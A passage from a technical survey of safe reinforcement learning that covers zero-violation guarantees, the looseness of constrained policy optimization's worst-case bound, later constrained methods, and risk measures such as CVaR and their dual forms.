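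With high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget d, and the regret over K episodes of H steps grows as √(n⁵H⁸K)/m, where m is the margin. The number of episodes in which the agent falls back on the safe policy grows as the logarithm of K. An earlier method for such environments needed computation of order K^H, which is 10³⁰ for a thousand episodes of ten steps, and it still violated the constraint. No one yet knows whether an algorithm with zero violation can avoid dividing the √K term by the margin. Kitamura and colleagues call their result episode-wise safety, but it limits only the expected cost of each episode's policy, so a single episode can still cost more than d.

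Robots have continuous states, and their dynamics are rarely linear in known features. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate model of the robot and draws many random variations of it. The algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below a slightly reduced budget in every variation. With enough variations, at least one is very close to the true dynamics with high probability, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference. As training data rule out some possible dynamics, the algorithm narrows the variations and can accept more policies.

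Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2η, every policy during training and the final policy have an expected cost within the budget. It assumes that the approximate model's error has a known limit B, and that some policy is safe under every model within an initial range that includes the true dynamics. For a robot with four state variables and η = 5%, the theorem requires at least 8,900 variations when B = 2 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ when B = 4. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

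In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method kept the estimated cost within the limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it. The method was also used to train a remote-controlled race car, starting from a data set of real drives, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in all three runs, although here the method used a group of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

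Vignola and colleagues state that their constraint applies to expected cost and does not guarantee that each trajectory has a cost of at most d. The probability 1 − 2η covers randomness in learning and in drawing the models, not randomness within an episode. They also note that expected cost is not directly observable, so their experiments estimate it by averaging a finite number of test runs.

### How much more data zero violation requires

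An agent can collect data first and return a policy at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare how many episodes this takes under two standards, both of which require the policy's expected return to be within ε of the best feasible value. If the policy may also violate the constraint by up to ε, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the minimum for an unconstrained problem. If the violation must be zero, it needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is again the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the budget. This also matches a known lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

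Guaranteeing zero violation takes about H²/ζ² times as many episodes as allowing a small violation. To allow for estimation errors, the algorithm uses a tighter budget, d − Δ. Lowering the budget by Δ can reduce the return by up to HΔ/ζ, for the same reason that m appears in the regret of OptPess-LP. Δ can therefore be at most about εζ/H if this loss is to stay below ε. The estimates must then be accurate to within Δ rather than ε, and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. With H = 100 and ζ = 5, H²/ζ² is 400.

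*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already obtained matching bounds for agents with a simulator that can generate a transition from any state and action. Liu, Li and Yang showed that an agent that must explore the real environment needs no more data, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) also tightens the budget, which reduces the data needed for zero violation from order 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε². *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) does the same to bring the cumulative violation of a policy-gradient method to zero.

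In Liu, Li and Yang's result, however, the policy with zero violation is a mixture of all the policies from training. Their proof bounds the signed sum of the violations and divides it by K, so individual policies in the mixture, including the last one, may exceed the budget.

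## Constrained policy optimization and its worst-case violation bound

To guarantee zero violation while training a robot, an algorithm needs a small environment, known features or a usable model of the robot. Developers who train neural networks to control robots often have none of these. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant for them. It changes the policy in small steps, and a theorem bounds how far the expected cost can exceed the budget after each step. Achiam and colleagues call this a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". But at the settings they used, the bound is larger than any violation a policy could commit.

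### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

Before each step, CPO has to predict whether a candidate policy π′ will stay within the budget d, using only data from the current policy π. Let J_C(π) be the expected discounted cost of π.

The prediction relies on the cost advantage of an action. This is the expected cost of taking the action once and then following π, minus the expected cost of following π from the start. Let h(s) be the average cost advantage of the actions that π′ chooses in state s. The performance-difference identity then gives the exact cost of the candidate:

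J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + Σ x′(s) h(s) / (1−γ)

where x′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends in state s. To prove it, follow one episode of π′. At each step, take the immediate cost, add the discounted cost that π would expect from the next state, and subtract the cost that π would expect from the present one. Over the whole episode the expected future costs cancel, except for the one at the start. What remains is the episode's total cost minus the cost that π would have expected at the outset, and averaging over episodes gives the identity.

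An algorithm cannot compute x′ without running π′. CPO therefore uses x(s), the shares for the current policy, and calls the result a surrogate:

surrogate cost = J_C(π) + Σ x(s) h(s) / (1−γ)

The surrogate agrees with the true cost for very small changes in the policy, but for larger ones it misses the combined effect of visiting different states and acting differently in them. Suppose a robot enters a corridor in 10% of episodes and, once inside, drives recklessly with probability 10%, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 1. A candidate policy raises both probabilities to 14%. The surrogate adds 0.4 for entering more often with the old driving and 0.4 for driving worse at the old rate of entry, so it predicts a cost of 1.8. The true cost is 100 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 1.96.

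### How wrong the prediction can be

The error in the surrogate is Σ (x′(s) − x(s)) h(s) / (1−γ). If A is the largest absolute value of h(s) in any state, the error is at most A/(1−γ) times Σ |x′(s) − x(s)|, the total difference between the two sets of shares.

That difference depends on how often the policies choose different actions. Total variation measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, it is 0.04 between a policy that drives recklessly 10% of the time and one that does so 14% of the time. Let T be the average total variation between π′ and π over the states that π visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that

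Σ |x′(s) − x(s)| ≤ 2γT / (1−γ)

T is roughly the chance that the two policies choose different actions at a given step. In the worst case, they never visit the same states again after that, and the rest of the episode amounts to at most 1/(1−γ) discounted steps. The factor γ appears because an action affects only later states. The factor 2 appears because moving time from one state to another lowers the first state's share and raises the second's by the same amount.

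Trust-region algorithms control total variation indirectly by limiting the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The KL divergence between p and q is the average of log(p/q) under p. Total variation is at most √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality), and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). So if the average KL divergence is at most δ, then T is at most √(δ/2), or about 7% for δ = 0.01.

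CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from π is at most δ. Adding the largest possible error to d gives the worst-case bound:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γA / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up costs over an episode, and the other from the old and new policies visiting different states. Earlier bounds of this type used the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. Achiam and colleagues replaced it with the average divergence across states, which practical trust-region algorithms limit.

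### What the bound allows

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A = 1, the allowed excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The table gives the same calculation for other discount factors, again with A = 1.

| γ | Largest possible discounted cost | Allowed excess at δ = 0.01 | δ needed for an excess of 1 |
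|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At δ = 5 × 10⁻⁹, the new policy could differ from the old one in only about one action in 20,000, so training would hardly progress.

A value of 1 for A is not extreme, because it only requires that in some state the new policy's choice of action raises the expected cost by 1, which could be one extra step in a forbidden area. A would be smaller if the policy changed only slightly in every state. If the total variation is at most 7% everywhere and the choice of action never changes the expected cost by more than 1, A is at most about 0.07. The excess at γ = 0.99 then falls to 99, which is still nearly the largest possible cost. But the trust region limits only the average change, so the policy may change drastically in a state it rarely visits. A developer also can't measure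 A from training data, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never seen.

The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. In the corridor example, the change from 10% to 14% stays within δ = 0.01, and the surrogate is too low by 0.16. Since A = 4 in this example, the bound at γ = 0.99 allows an excess of about 5,600.

Much of this slack comes from assuming that one different action can separate the two policies for the rest of the episode. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) examines the corresponding bound for expected return, which falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even when returns are scaled so that the true difference stays finite. Yet trust-region algorithms perform best in experiments when γ is close to 1. The paper replaces one factor of 1/(1−γ) with an ergodicity coefficient, which is small when the influence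 of past states fades quickly. If the next state did not depend on the current one, the coefficient would be 1, and the same substitution in the cost bound would reduce the excess from 1,400 to 14.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for undiscounted long-run averages. When an agent can get quickly from any state to any other, small changes in its policy have little effect on where it spends its time. This helps least with lasting damage, because a robot that stays broken for a long time can't quickly return to the states where it works.

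The derivation also produces an update that requires the surrogate cost plus the largest possible error to be at most d. If the first policy is within the budget, so are all later ones, and the expected return never falls. Achiam and colleagues present this update but do not use it, because its steps might be too small when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, a policy whose cost is 1 below the budget could move by a KL divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, even if the surrogate cost did not rise. CPO drops the error term and uses a fixed trust region instead.

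Omitting these penalties is still standard practice. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the ordinary divergence penalties out of its implemented algorithm. It notes that earlier work generally keeps such constants out of training because they can be large enough for the constraint to outweigh the reward.

### Worst case over policies, not over episodes

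The bound is worst-case over the policies in the trust region. Whichever one the optimizer picks, its expected cost stays within the limit. Expected cost is an average over episodes, so the bound does not limit the cost of the worst episode.

In the safe/reckless example, the reckless action has a cost of 100 and the budget is 10. With exact information, CPO raises the probability of the reckless action to 10% and stops there. The agent makes only one choice, so the surrogate is exact and the constraint violation is zero, although one episode in ten still has a cost of 100. Because CPO limits the policy directly, it can settle on this mixture of actions rather than alternate between extremes as multiplier methods do.

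Markov's inequality adds no information here, because with a budget of 10 and an excess of 1,400 it limits only the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds 1,410, and no episode can reach that total.

The bound applies to each update separately. Every ordinary update must bring the surrogate cost within d, so the permitted violation does not grow from one policy to the next. But each policy in training may violate the constraint by the full amount the bound allows, so the sum of positive violations can grow in proportion to the number of updates. The linear programming methods for small environments limit this sum to the order of √K over K episodes. The guarantee for expected return is weaker than the one for cost, because it limits only the loss relative to the previous policy, and these losses can add up.

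### The algorithm that developers run

Finding the best policy in the trust region exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The implemented version of CPO approximates it. For a single budget, each update has these steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and collects a batch of data. From the batch, the algorithm estimates the expected cost, the gradient g of the return, the gradient b of the cost, and a matrix H that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the network's parameters change.
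2. The algorithm treats return and cost as linear in the parameter change u, and the KL divergence as quadratic. It looks for the u with the largest g·u for which the estimated cost plus b·u is at most d and ½uᵀHu is at most δ.
3. It solves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns: the price λ on cost and a second multiplier κ for the trust region. The proposed change is u = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ. Inverting H directly would take too much computation, so the algorithm approximates the result with the conjugate gradient method.
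4. If no change within the trust region can bring the linearized cost down to d, the algorithm proposes a recovery step instead, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows.
5. A line search shortens the proposed change until the new policy satisfies the surrogate cost limit and the trust region, according to estimates from the batch.

The algorithm computes λ from scratch at every update, so λ does not lag behind the agent's behavior as it can in a primal-dual method.

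Achiam and colleagues also use cost shaping, which adds a nonnegative term to the original cost as a safety factor. In their experiments, this term is a second neural network's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The agent therefore starts to incur cost before it reaches an unsafe state, and keeping the shaped cost within d leaves some margin for the true cost.

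Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in CPO's update: the sampled data, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Only the first directly breaks the cost bound. The proof requires only that the new policy's surrogate cost is at most d and its average KL divergence is at most δ, however the algorithm found the policy. If the line search could check both conditions exactly, the bound would hold despite the other approximations, though they might reduce the reward gained or force smaller steps. Because the line search checks only estimates, a policy can pass while its true surrogate cost is above d. The theorem also doesn't cover recovery steps, since the policy they produce may still have a surrogate cost above d.

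The sampling error can be large. In the 2017 experiments with the humanoid robot, each batch had 50,000 steps and each episode lasted up to 1,000, so a batch could hold as few as 50 episodes. In the safe/reckless example, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, so an average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of about 4.2, against a budget of 10.

Rare disasters are even harder to detect. A policy that costs 10,000 in one episode per thousand and nothing otherwise also has an expected cost of 10. But 95% of batches of 50 episodes would contain no disaster, so the measured cost would be zero and the algorithm would treat the whole budget as unused.

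Errors in estimating the cost advantage can also lead to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found that, for the more complex robots, one setting of their estimator made the estimated cost gradient much too large, which led the algorithm to take such steps. They chose a better setting by trying three values.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO's bound to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. They acknowledge that neither CPO's bound nor theirs accounts for estimation error. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) accounts for this error by calculating how many episodes are enough to keep an update safe with a chosen probability.

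More data would not close the whole gap, because CPO's theorem permits an excess of up to √(2δ)γA/(1−γ)² even with infinite samples if the update does not include the error term. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples, which is true of the update that includes the full error term.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the second and third sources of error with FOCOPS. This method derives a formula for the best policy in the trust region, without restricting the policy to a neural network, and then trains a network to match it. CPO's bound covers the policy given by the formula, but the trained network only approximates that policy.

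### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running quickly around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the strip. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" robot, and a simple humanoid, which did only the Circle task.

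| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |

They compared CPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a common algorithm that ignores the cost limit, and with a primal-dual method. To make the second comparison fair, they gave the primal-dual method the same trust-region updates as CPO. Kushwaha and colleagues call this combination TRPO-Lagrangian.

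TRPO's policies broke the limits, which confirmed that the constraints conflicted with the reward. CPO brought the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks and kept it there. The primal-dual method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected before then. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then rose sharply because leaving the strip now earned more reward and λ did not rise quickly enough. Starting λ at 1,000 in the two point-mass tasks kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the return.

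Most of these curves show the shaped cost, because that is what the algorithm constrained. Point-Gather is the exception because its episodes were too short for shaping to be useful. In a separate comparison of the true cost with and without shaping, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, and without it the agents came close to satisfying the constraint. Some of CPO's success in meeting the true limit therefore came from the added margin.

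The curves also average over several training runs, and each run's cost is an average over episodes. A curve at the limit could combine one run above the limit with another below it. It also does not show the highest-cost episodes, which researchers measured separately in 2026.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, for which the allowed excess is 5,600 times A. The bound would limit the excess to 10, the whole budget in Ant-Circle, only if A were below 0.002. The experiments are therefore evidence that typical updates stay near the limit in these tasks, but the theorem cannot explain why.

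### Fixed penalties

Achiam and colleagues also trained agents with TRPO and a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty of 1 pursued reward and incurred massive costs, while those trained with a penalty of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which recalculates the penalty at each update, earned reward while keeping the cost near the limit.

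The search tried only three values, and a penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked. But the primal-dual runs suggest that a fixed penalty is hard to choose because the right value can change during training. Even a moderate penalty may make standing still the best option before an ant can run, yet be too small to keep it inside the strip once it can.

### A variational version and later comparisons

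*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO, a method that splits each update into two steps. It first computes, for a sample of states, the action probabilities that maximize reward within the cost limit and a trust region. It then trains the neural network to imitate these probabilities, within a second trust region.

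The second part does not check cost, so the proof cannot assume that the network's surrogate cost is at most d. If the previous policy was within the budget, the surrogate cost can exceed d by at most A/(1−γ), and the bound becomes

J_C(π′) ≤ d + A/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γA / (1−γ)²

where δ is now the size of the second trust region. At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A = 1, the new term adds 100, and the total excess is about 1,500. The new term alone equals the largest possible discounted cost when each step costs at most 1.

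Liu and colleagues also prove that the method can recover from a bad update. If the second trust region is smaller than the first, then after one bad update from a policy within the budget, the next round can still find ideal action probabilities that satisfy the constraint, because the earlier policy lies within the first trust region. For two bad updates in a row, their proof requires the second trust region to be less than an eighth the size of the first. The guarantee does not cover the network that imitates the ideal probabilities.

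CVPO has a looser bound than CPO but did better in the CVPO paper's tests. On simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal or press buttons while avoiding obstacles, CPO failed to keep its average cost within the limit, probably because of approximation errors. CVPO satisfied the constraints better than most of the other methods and reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times less total cost during training. It can reuse old data, so it needs far fewer steps in which the agent might do harm. The worst-case bound does not reflect this advantage because it does not depend on the number of training steps.

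The primal-dual methods also did better than CPO in these tests, the reverse of the 2017 result. In 2024, Milosevic and colleagues found something similar on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robots, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Averaged across the tasks, CPO's final policies were over the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian's were within it. The researchers attribute CPO's violations to noisy cost estimates and to its constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

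C-TRPO measures the distance between policies so that it grows without bound as the expected cost approaches the limit. A trust region of any finite size then contains only policies within the limit. An exact version that started from a safe policy would never violate the constraint, but it would need the true expected cost of every candidate policy, so the implemented version uses a surrogate, as CPO does. C-TRPO's final policies were within the limit and earned about as much reward as those of the leading methods. Its total violation during training, counting only amounts above the limit, was also well below TRPO-Lagrangian's, because TRPO-Lagrangian kept swinging above and below the limit before it settled.

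## Conditional value at risk and other measures of bad outcomes

CPO, C-TRPO and the primal-dual methods limit average cost, so even a policy that satisfies the limit exactly can have episodes with very high cost. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, accepts averages for long-run operation, where good and bad outcomes can offset each other, but he finds them "generally ridiculous" for a constraint such as the safety of a structure. By then, financial mathematicians had developed risk measures that depend mainly on the bad outcomes, and reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted several.

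### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes.

In the safe/reckless example, the best policy under a mean budget of 10 has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and no cost in the rest. At α = 0.1, its VaR is 0, because no more than 10% of episodes have any cost. Its CVaR is 100, because the worst 10% are exactly the reckless episodes. If the reckless action had a cost of a million instead of 100, the VaR would still be 0. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) criticizes VaR because it does not measure losses beyond its threshold.

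At α = 0.2, the tail contains the reckless 10% of episodes and an equal number of safe ones, so the CVaR is 50. Including only some of the safe episodes is a technical complication, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided by assuming that the distribution of losses has no jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later removed this assumption. The 1999 paper also introduced the formula that most CVaR algorithms use:

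CVaR_α(C) = min over w of { w + E[max(0, C − w)] / α }

A small increase in w raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by Pr(C > w)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than w, and it reaches its minimum at the VaR. There, the second term is the average excess over w among the worst fraction α of episodes, so adding w gives their average cost. In the example with α = 0.1, the expression is w + (100 − w) = 100 for every w from 0 to 100.

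It follows that a policy has a CVaR of at most d exactly when, for some threshold w,

E[max(0, C − w)] ≤ α(d − w)

A CVaR limit therefore limits the average amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold. For example, with α = 0.1, d = 25 and w = 20, the average excess over 20 must be at most 0.5.

### Other risk measures

Mean-variance criteria add a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation to the mean. Unusually good episodes increase both measures, just as unusually bad ones do.

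The entropic risk measure of a cost C is (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], where θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives high-cost episodes more weight. As θ approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean, and as θ grows, it approaches the highest possible cost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also describes the entropic value at risk (EVaR). For costs, EVaR is the smallest value, over all θ, of the entropic measure plus log(1/α)/θ.

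A spectral measure averages the costs of all episodes with weights that never decrease as the cost rises. Mixtures of CVaRs at different tail fractions are spectral measures. For instance, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 gives 55 in the safe/reckless example.

The table shows these measures for the policy from the safe/reckless example and for one with rarer, larger disasters. Both policies have a mean cost of 10.

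| Measure | 10% of episodes cost 100 | 0.1% of episodes cost 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 316 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 16 | 9,309 |
| EVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | about 4,320 |

CVaR at α = 0.1 does not distinguish the two policies, because it averages over the tail and all the harm lies there. The entropic measure does distinguish them, but its value depends heavily on θ. For the policy with rare disasters, it falls from 9,309 to 17 when θ is reduced to 0.0001.

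The choice of measure matters most when the distribution of costs is skewed, as it is with rare disasters. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimizing variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same investment portfolio if losses are normally distributed, α is at most one half and the required average return is a binding constraint.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have. For costs, they are:

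- Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every outcome raises the measure by that amount.
- If one cost is never higher than another, its measure is not higher either.
- Doubling every cost doubles the measure, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- The measure of two costs added together is at most the sum of their separate measures.

VaR lacks the last property, subadditivity. Suppose an episode has two stages, each of which independently costs 100 with probability 8%. At α = 0.1, each stage has a VaR of 0, so checking the stages separately would reveal no risk. But at least one stage incurs the cost in about 15% of episodes, so the VaR of the total is 100. The CVaR of each stage is 80, and the CVaR of the total is about 106, which is below the sum of 160. Because CVaR is subadditive, if each part of a task stays within its own CVaR budget, the CVaR of the whole task is at most the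 sum of those budgets.

The mean plus one standard deviation violates the second property. A policy that costs 100 in every episode scores 100. If it cost nothing in 10% of episodes and 100 in the rest, its score would rise to 120, because the free episodes raise the standard deviation by more than they lower the mean. The entropic measure violates the third property. At θ = 0.01, doubling the costs in the safe/reckless example raises the measure from 16 to 49, so θ has to be chosen to suit the units of cost.

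CVaR, EVaR and the spectral measures are coherent. Coherence rules out certain contradictions, but it does not ensure that a measure gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The plain mean is also coherent, and Rockafellar calls it "feeble" as a measure of risk.

### What a CVaR limit adds

If cost is never negative, the worst α of episodes contribute α × CVaR to the mean, and the other episodes cannot reduce it. The CVaR is also at least the mean, since it averages only the most expensive episodes. Hence

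E[C] ≤ CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α

A mean limit of αd therefore implies a CVaR limit of d, which in turn implies a mean limit of d. At α = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 25 is stricter than a mean limit of 25 but looser than a mean limit of 2.5.

A CVaR limit also restricts how often disasters can happen. Let p be the probability that an episode costs b or more. If p were at least α, every episode in the tail would cost at least b, and so the CVaR would be at least b. If the CVaR is below b, all the episodes that cost b or more must therefore fit within the tail. They contribute at least pb/α to its average, which gives

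Pr(C ≥ b) ≤ α × CVaR_α(C) / b

With α = 0.1 and a CVaR budget of 25, a disaster costing 10,000 can happen in at most 0.025% of episodes. With a mean limit of 25, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.25%. For a system that runs a million episodes a day, the bounds are 250 and 2,500 disasters a day. A policy whose only cost is the disaster can reach either bound exactly, so neither bound can be tightened without more information. Limiting CVaR instead of the mean lowers the bound by a factor of at most 1/α, and it still permits a disaster of any size if it is rare enough.

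When fewer than a fraction α of episodes have any cost, the CVaR is the mean cost divided by α, so a CVaR limit is equivalent to a mean limit with a budget α times as large. In the safe/reckless example, a CVaR budget of 10 at α = 0.1 has the same effect as a mean budget of 1. Either one reduces use of the reckless action from 10% of episodes to 1%, and the expected return from 1 to 0.1.

Mean limits and CVaR limits differ when ordinary episodes have costs too. Suppose a robot's normal wear costs 20 per episode. A mean limit of 2.5 would prevent the robot from operating. A CVaR limit of 25 would let it operate, and would also allow a disaster costing 10,000 in about 0.005% of episodes. A mean limit of 25 would allow the disaster ten times as often.

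CVaR also depends on how harm is distributed among episodes. In the earlier ten-step example, a policy that decides once per episode whether to be reckless has the same mean cost as one that decides again at each step, but at α = 0.1 the first has a CVaR of 100 and the second about 28. A CVaR limit of 30 would therefore forbid the first policy, which concentrates harm in a few episodes, and allow the second.

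If C is the discounted cost, a CVaR limit, like a mean limit, gives little weight to harm that comes late.

### Changes in the world that CVaR covers

CVaR can also be written as a worst-case mean:

CVaR_α(C) = max over Q of E_Q[C]

where Q is any probability distribution over episodes that makes no episode more than 1/α times as likely as before. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes this as letting the probability of any outcome rise by a factor of at most 1/α. The worst choice of Q, which *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives explicitly, multiplies the probability of every episode in the tail by 1/α and reduces all others to zero. The result is the average over the tail.

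This is the dual form of CVaR, and every coherent measure has a dual form with its own set of alternative distributions. For the mean, the set contains only the original distribution. For EVaR, it contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most log(1/α). For the entropic measure, it contains every distribution that adds no new outcomes, but the measure subtracts a penalty proportional to each distribution's KL divergence from the original.

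A CVaR limit therefore also bounds the mean cost in some environments that differ from the one used in training. Suppose a robot falls in 1% of episodes and each fall costs 1,000. Its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. If a wetter floor raises the rate to 8% without making any episode more than ten times as likely, the mean cost rises to 80, which is within the bound of 100. At a rate of 15%, episodes with falls would be fifteen times as likely, so the bound would not apply, and the mean cost would be 150.

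The guarantee for the new environment covers only the mean. To limit the CVaR at α = 0.1 in every environment where no episode is more than ten times as likely as in the original, a developer has to limit the CVaR in the original environment at α = 0.01, because the two factors of ten multiply.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, express the same result in terms of transition probabilities. An imagined adversary may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, provided that the factors along every possible episode multiply to at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, it could make one transition in an episode ten times as likely, or two about three times as likely each, but not every transition ten times as likely. Grand-Clément notes that the adversary's changes may have to depend on the whole history of the episode. CVaR can therefore also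 guard against environments that a developer would not expect, such as a floor that becomes slippery only after the robot has fallen once.

Small changes to the transition probabilities at each step can compound beyond what the guarantee allows. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each of ten steps. If that chance doubles to 2%, an episode with four slips becomes about 15 times as likely. This exceeds the factor of 10 allowed at α = 0.1, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though no single transition is more than twice as likely.

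A related approach applies CVaR at each step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows. The adversary can then multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1/α at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative. Over ten steps at α = 0.1, an episode could become up to ten billion times as likely. This nested version is easier to calculate one step at a time, but Grand-Clément points out that its value can depend on when costs arrive as well as on the distribution of the total cost. Limiting it is therefore not the same as limiting the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

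Reweighting cannot introduce an event that had probability zero, because it only multiplies existing probabilities, as Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. This is why the CVaR agent in the driving task of Löhr and colleagues still entered the hazard when its data included no crashes. The dual form also does not cover changes in how much harm an event does. If a fall starts to cost 5,000 because people now walk near the robot, the old CVaR does not bound the new mean.

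Some of the reweighting may apply to the agent's randomness rather than the environment's. In the safe/reckless example, the only random event is the agent's choice of action, and the reweighting makes the reckless choice certain. Godbout and Durand consider only policies that do not randomize, which keeps the agent's randomness separate from the environment's.

### Can a reward function express these goals?

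If an ordinary reward could reproduce a CVaR criterion or a constraint, developers could use standard algorithms without a separate theory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when this is possible with scalar Markovian rewards, which give a single number at each step based only on the current state and action.

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make one particular policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if expected return gives the same ranking. They argue that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

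Their first theorem covers tasks with several rewards, where the ranking of policies depends on the expected returns J₁, …, J_k. A single reward can express such a task only if some weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so if the single reward's expected return depends only on J₁, …, J_k, it must be a linear function of them.

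A single reward cannot express most constrained problems. Skalse and Abate rank policies that miss a required level of one reward by how close they come to it, and rank policies that reach that level by their performance on a second reward. A single reward can give this ranking only if the two rewards already rank all policies the same way, every policy meets the requirement, or no policy can exceed it.

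Skalse and Abate consider a risk-sensitive agent that maximizes the average of a concave function of its return. Under the square root, a certain return of 5 is worth 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth 1.66, although the gamble has the higher mean. Their second theorem assumes that the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. Under this assumption, if two rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, the return under one must equal the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No reward can therefore produce a return that is the logarithm, exponential or quadratic utility of another reward's return, except in trivial cases. The exponential case includes the utility behind the entropic measure. The proof needs γ ≥ 0.5 so that sequences that switch between two transitions can divide discounted time between them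 in any proportion. They do not know whether the theorem itself needs the assumption, but developers nearly always use a higher γ.

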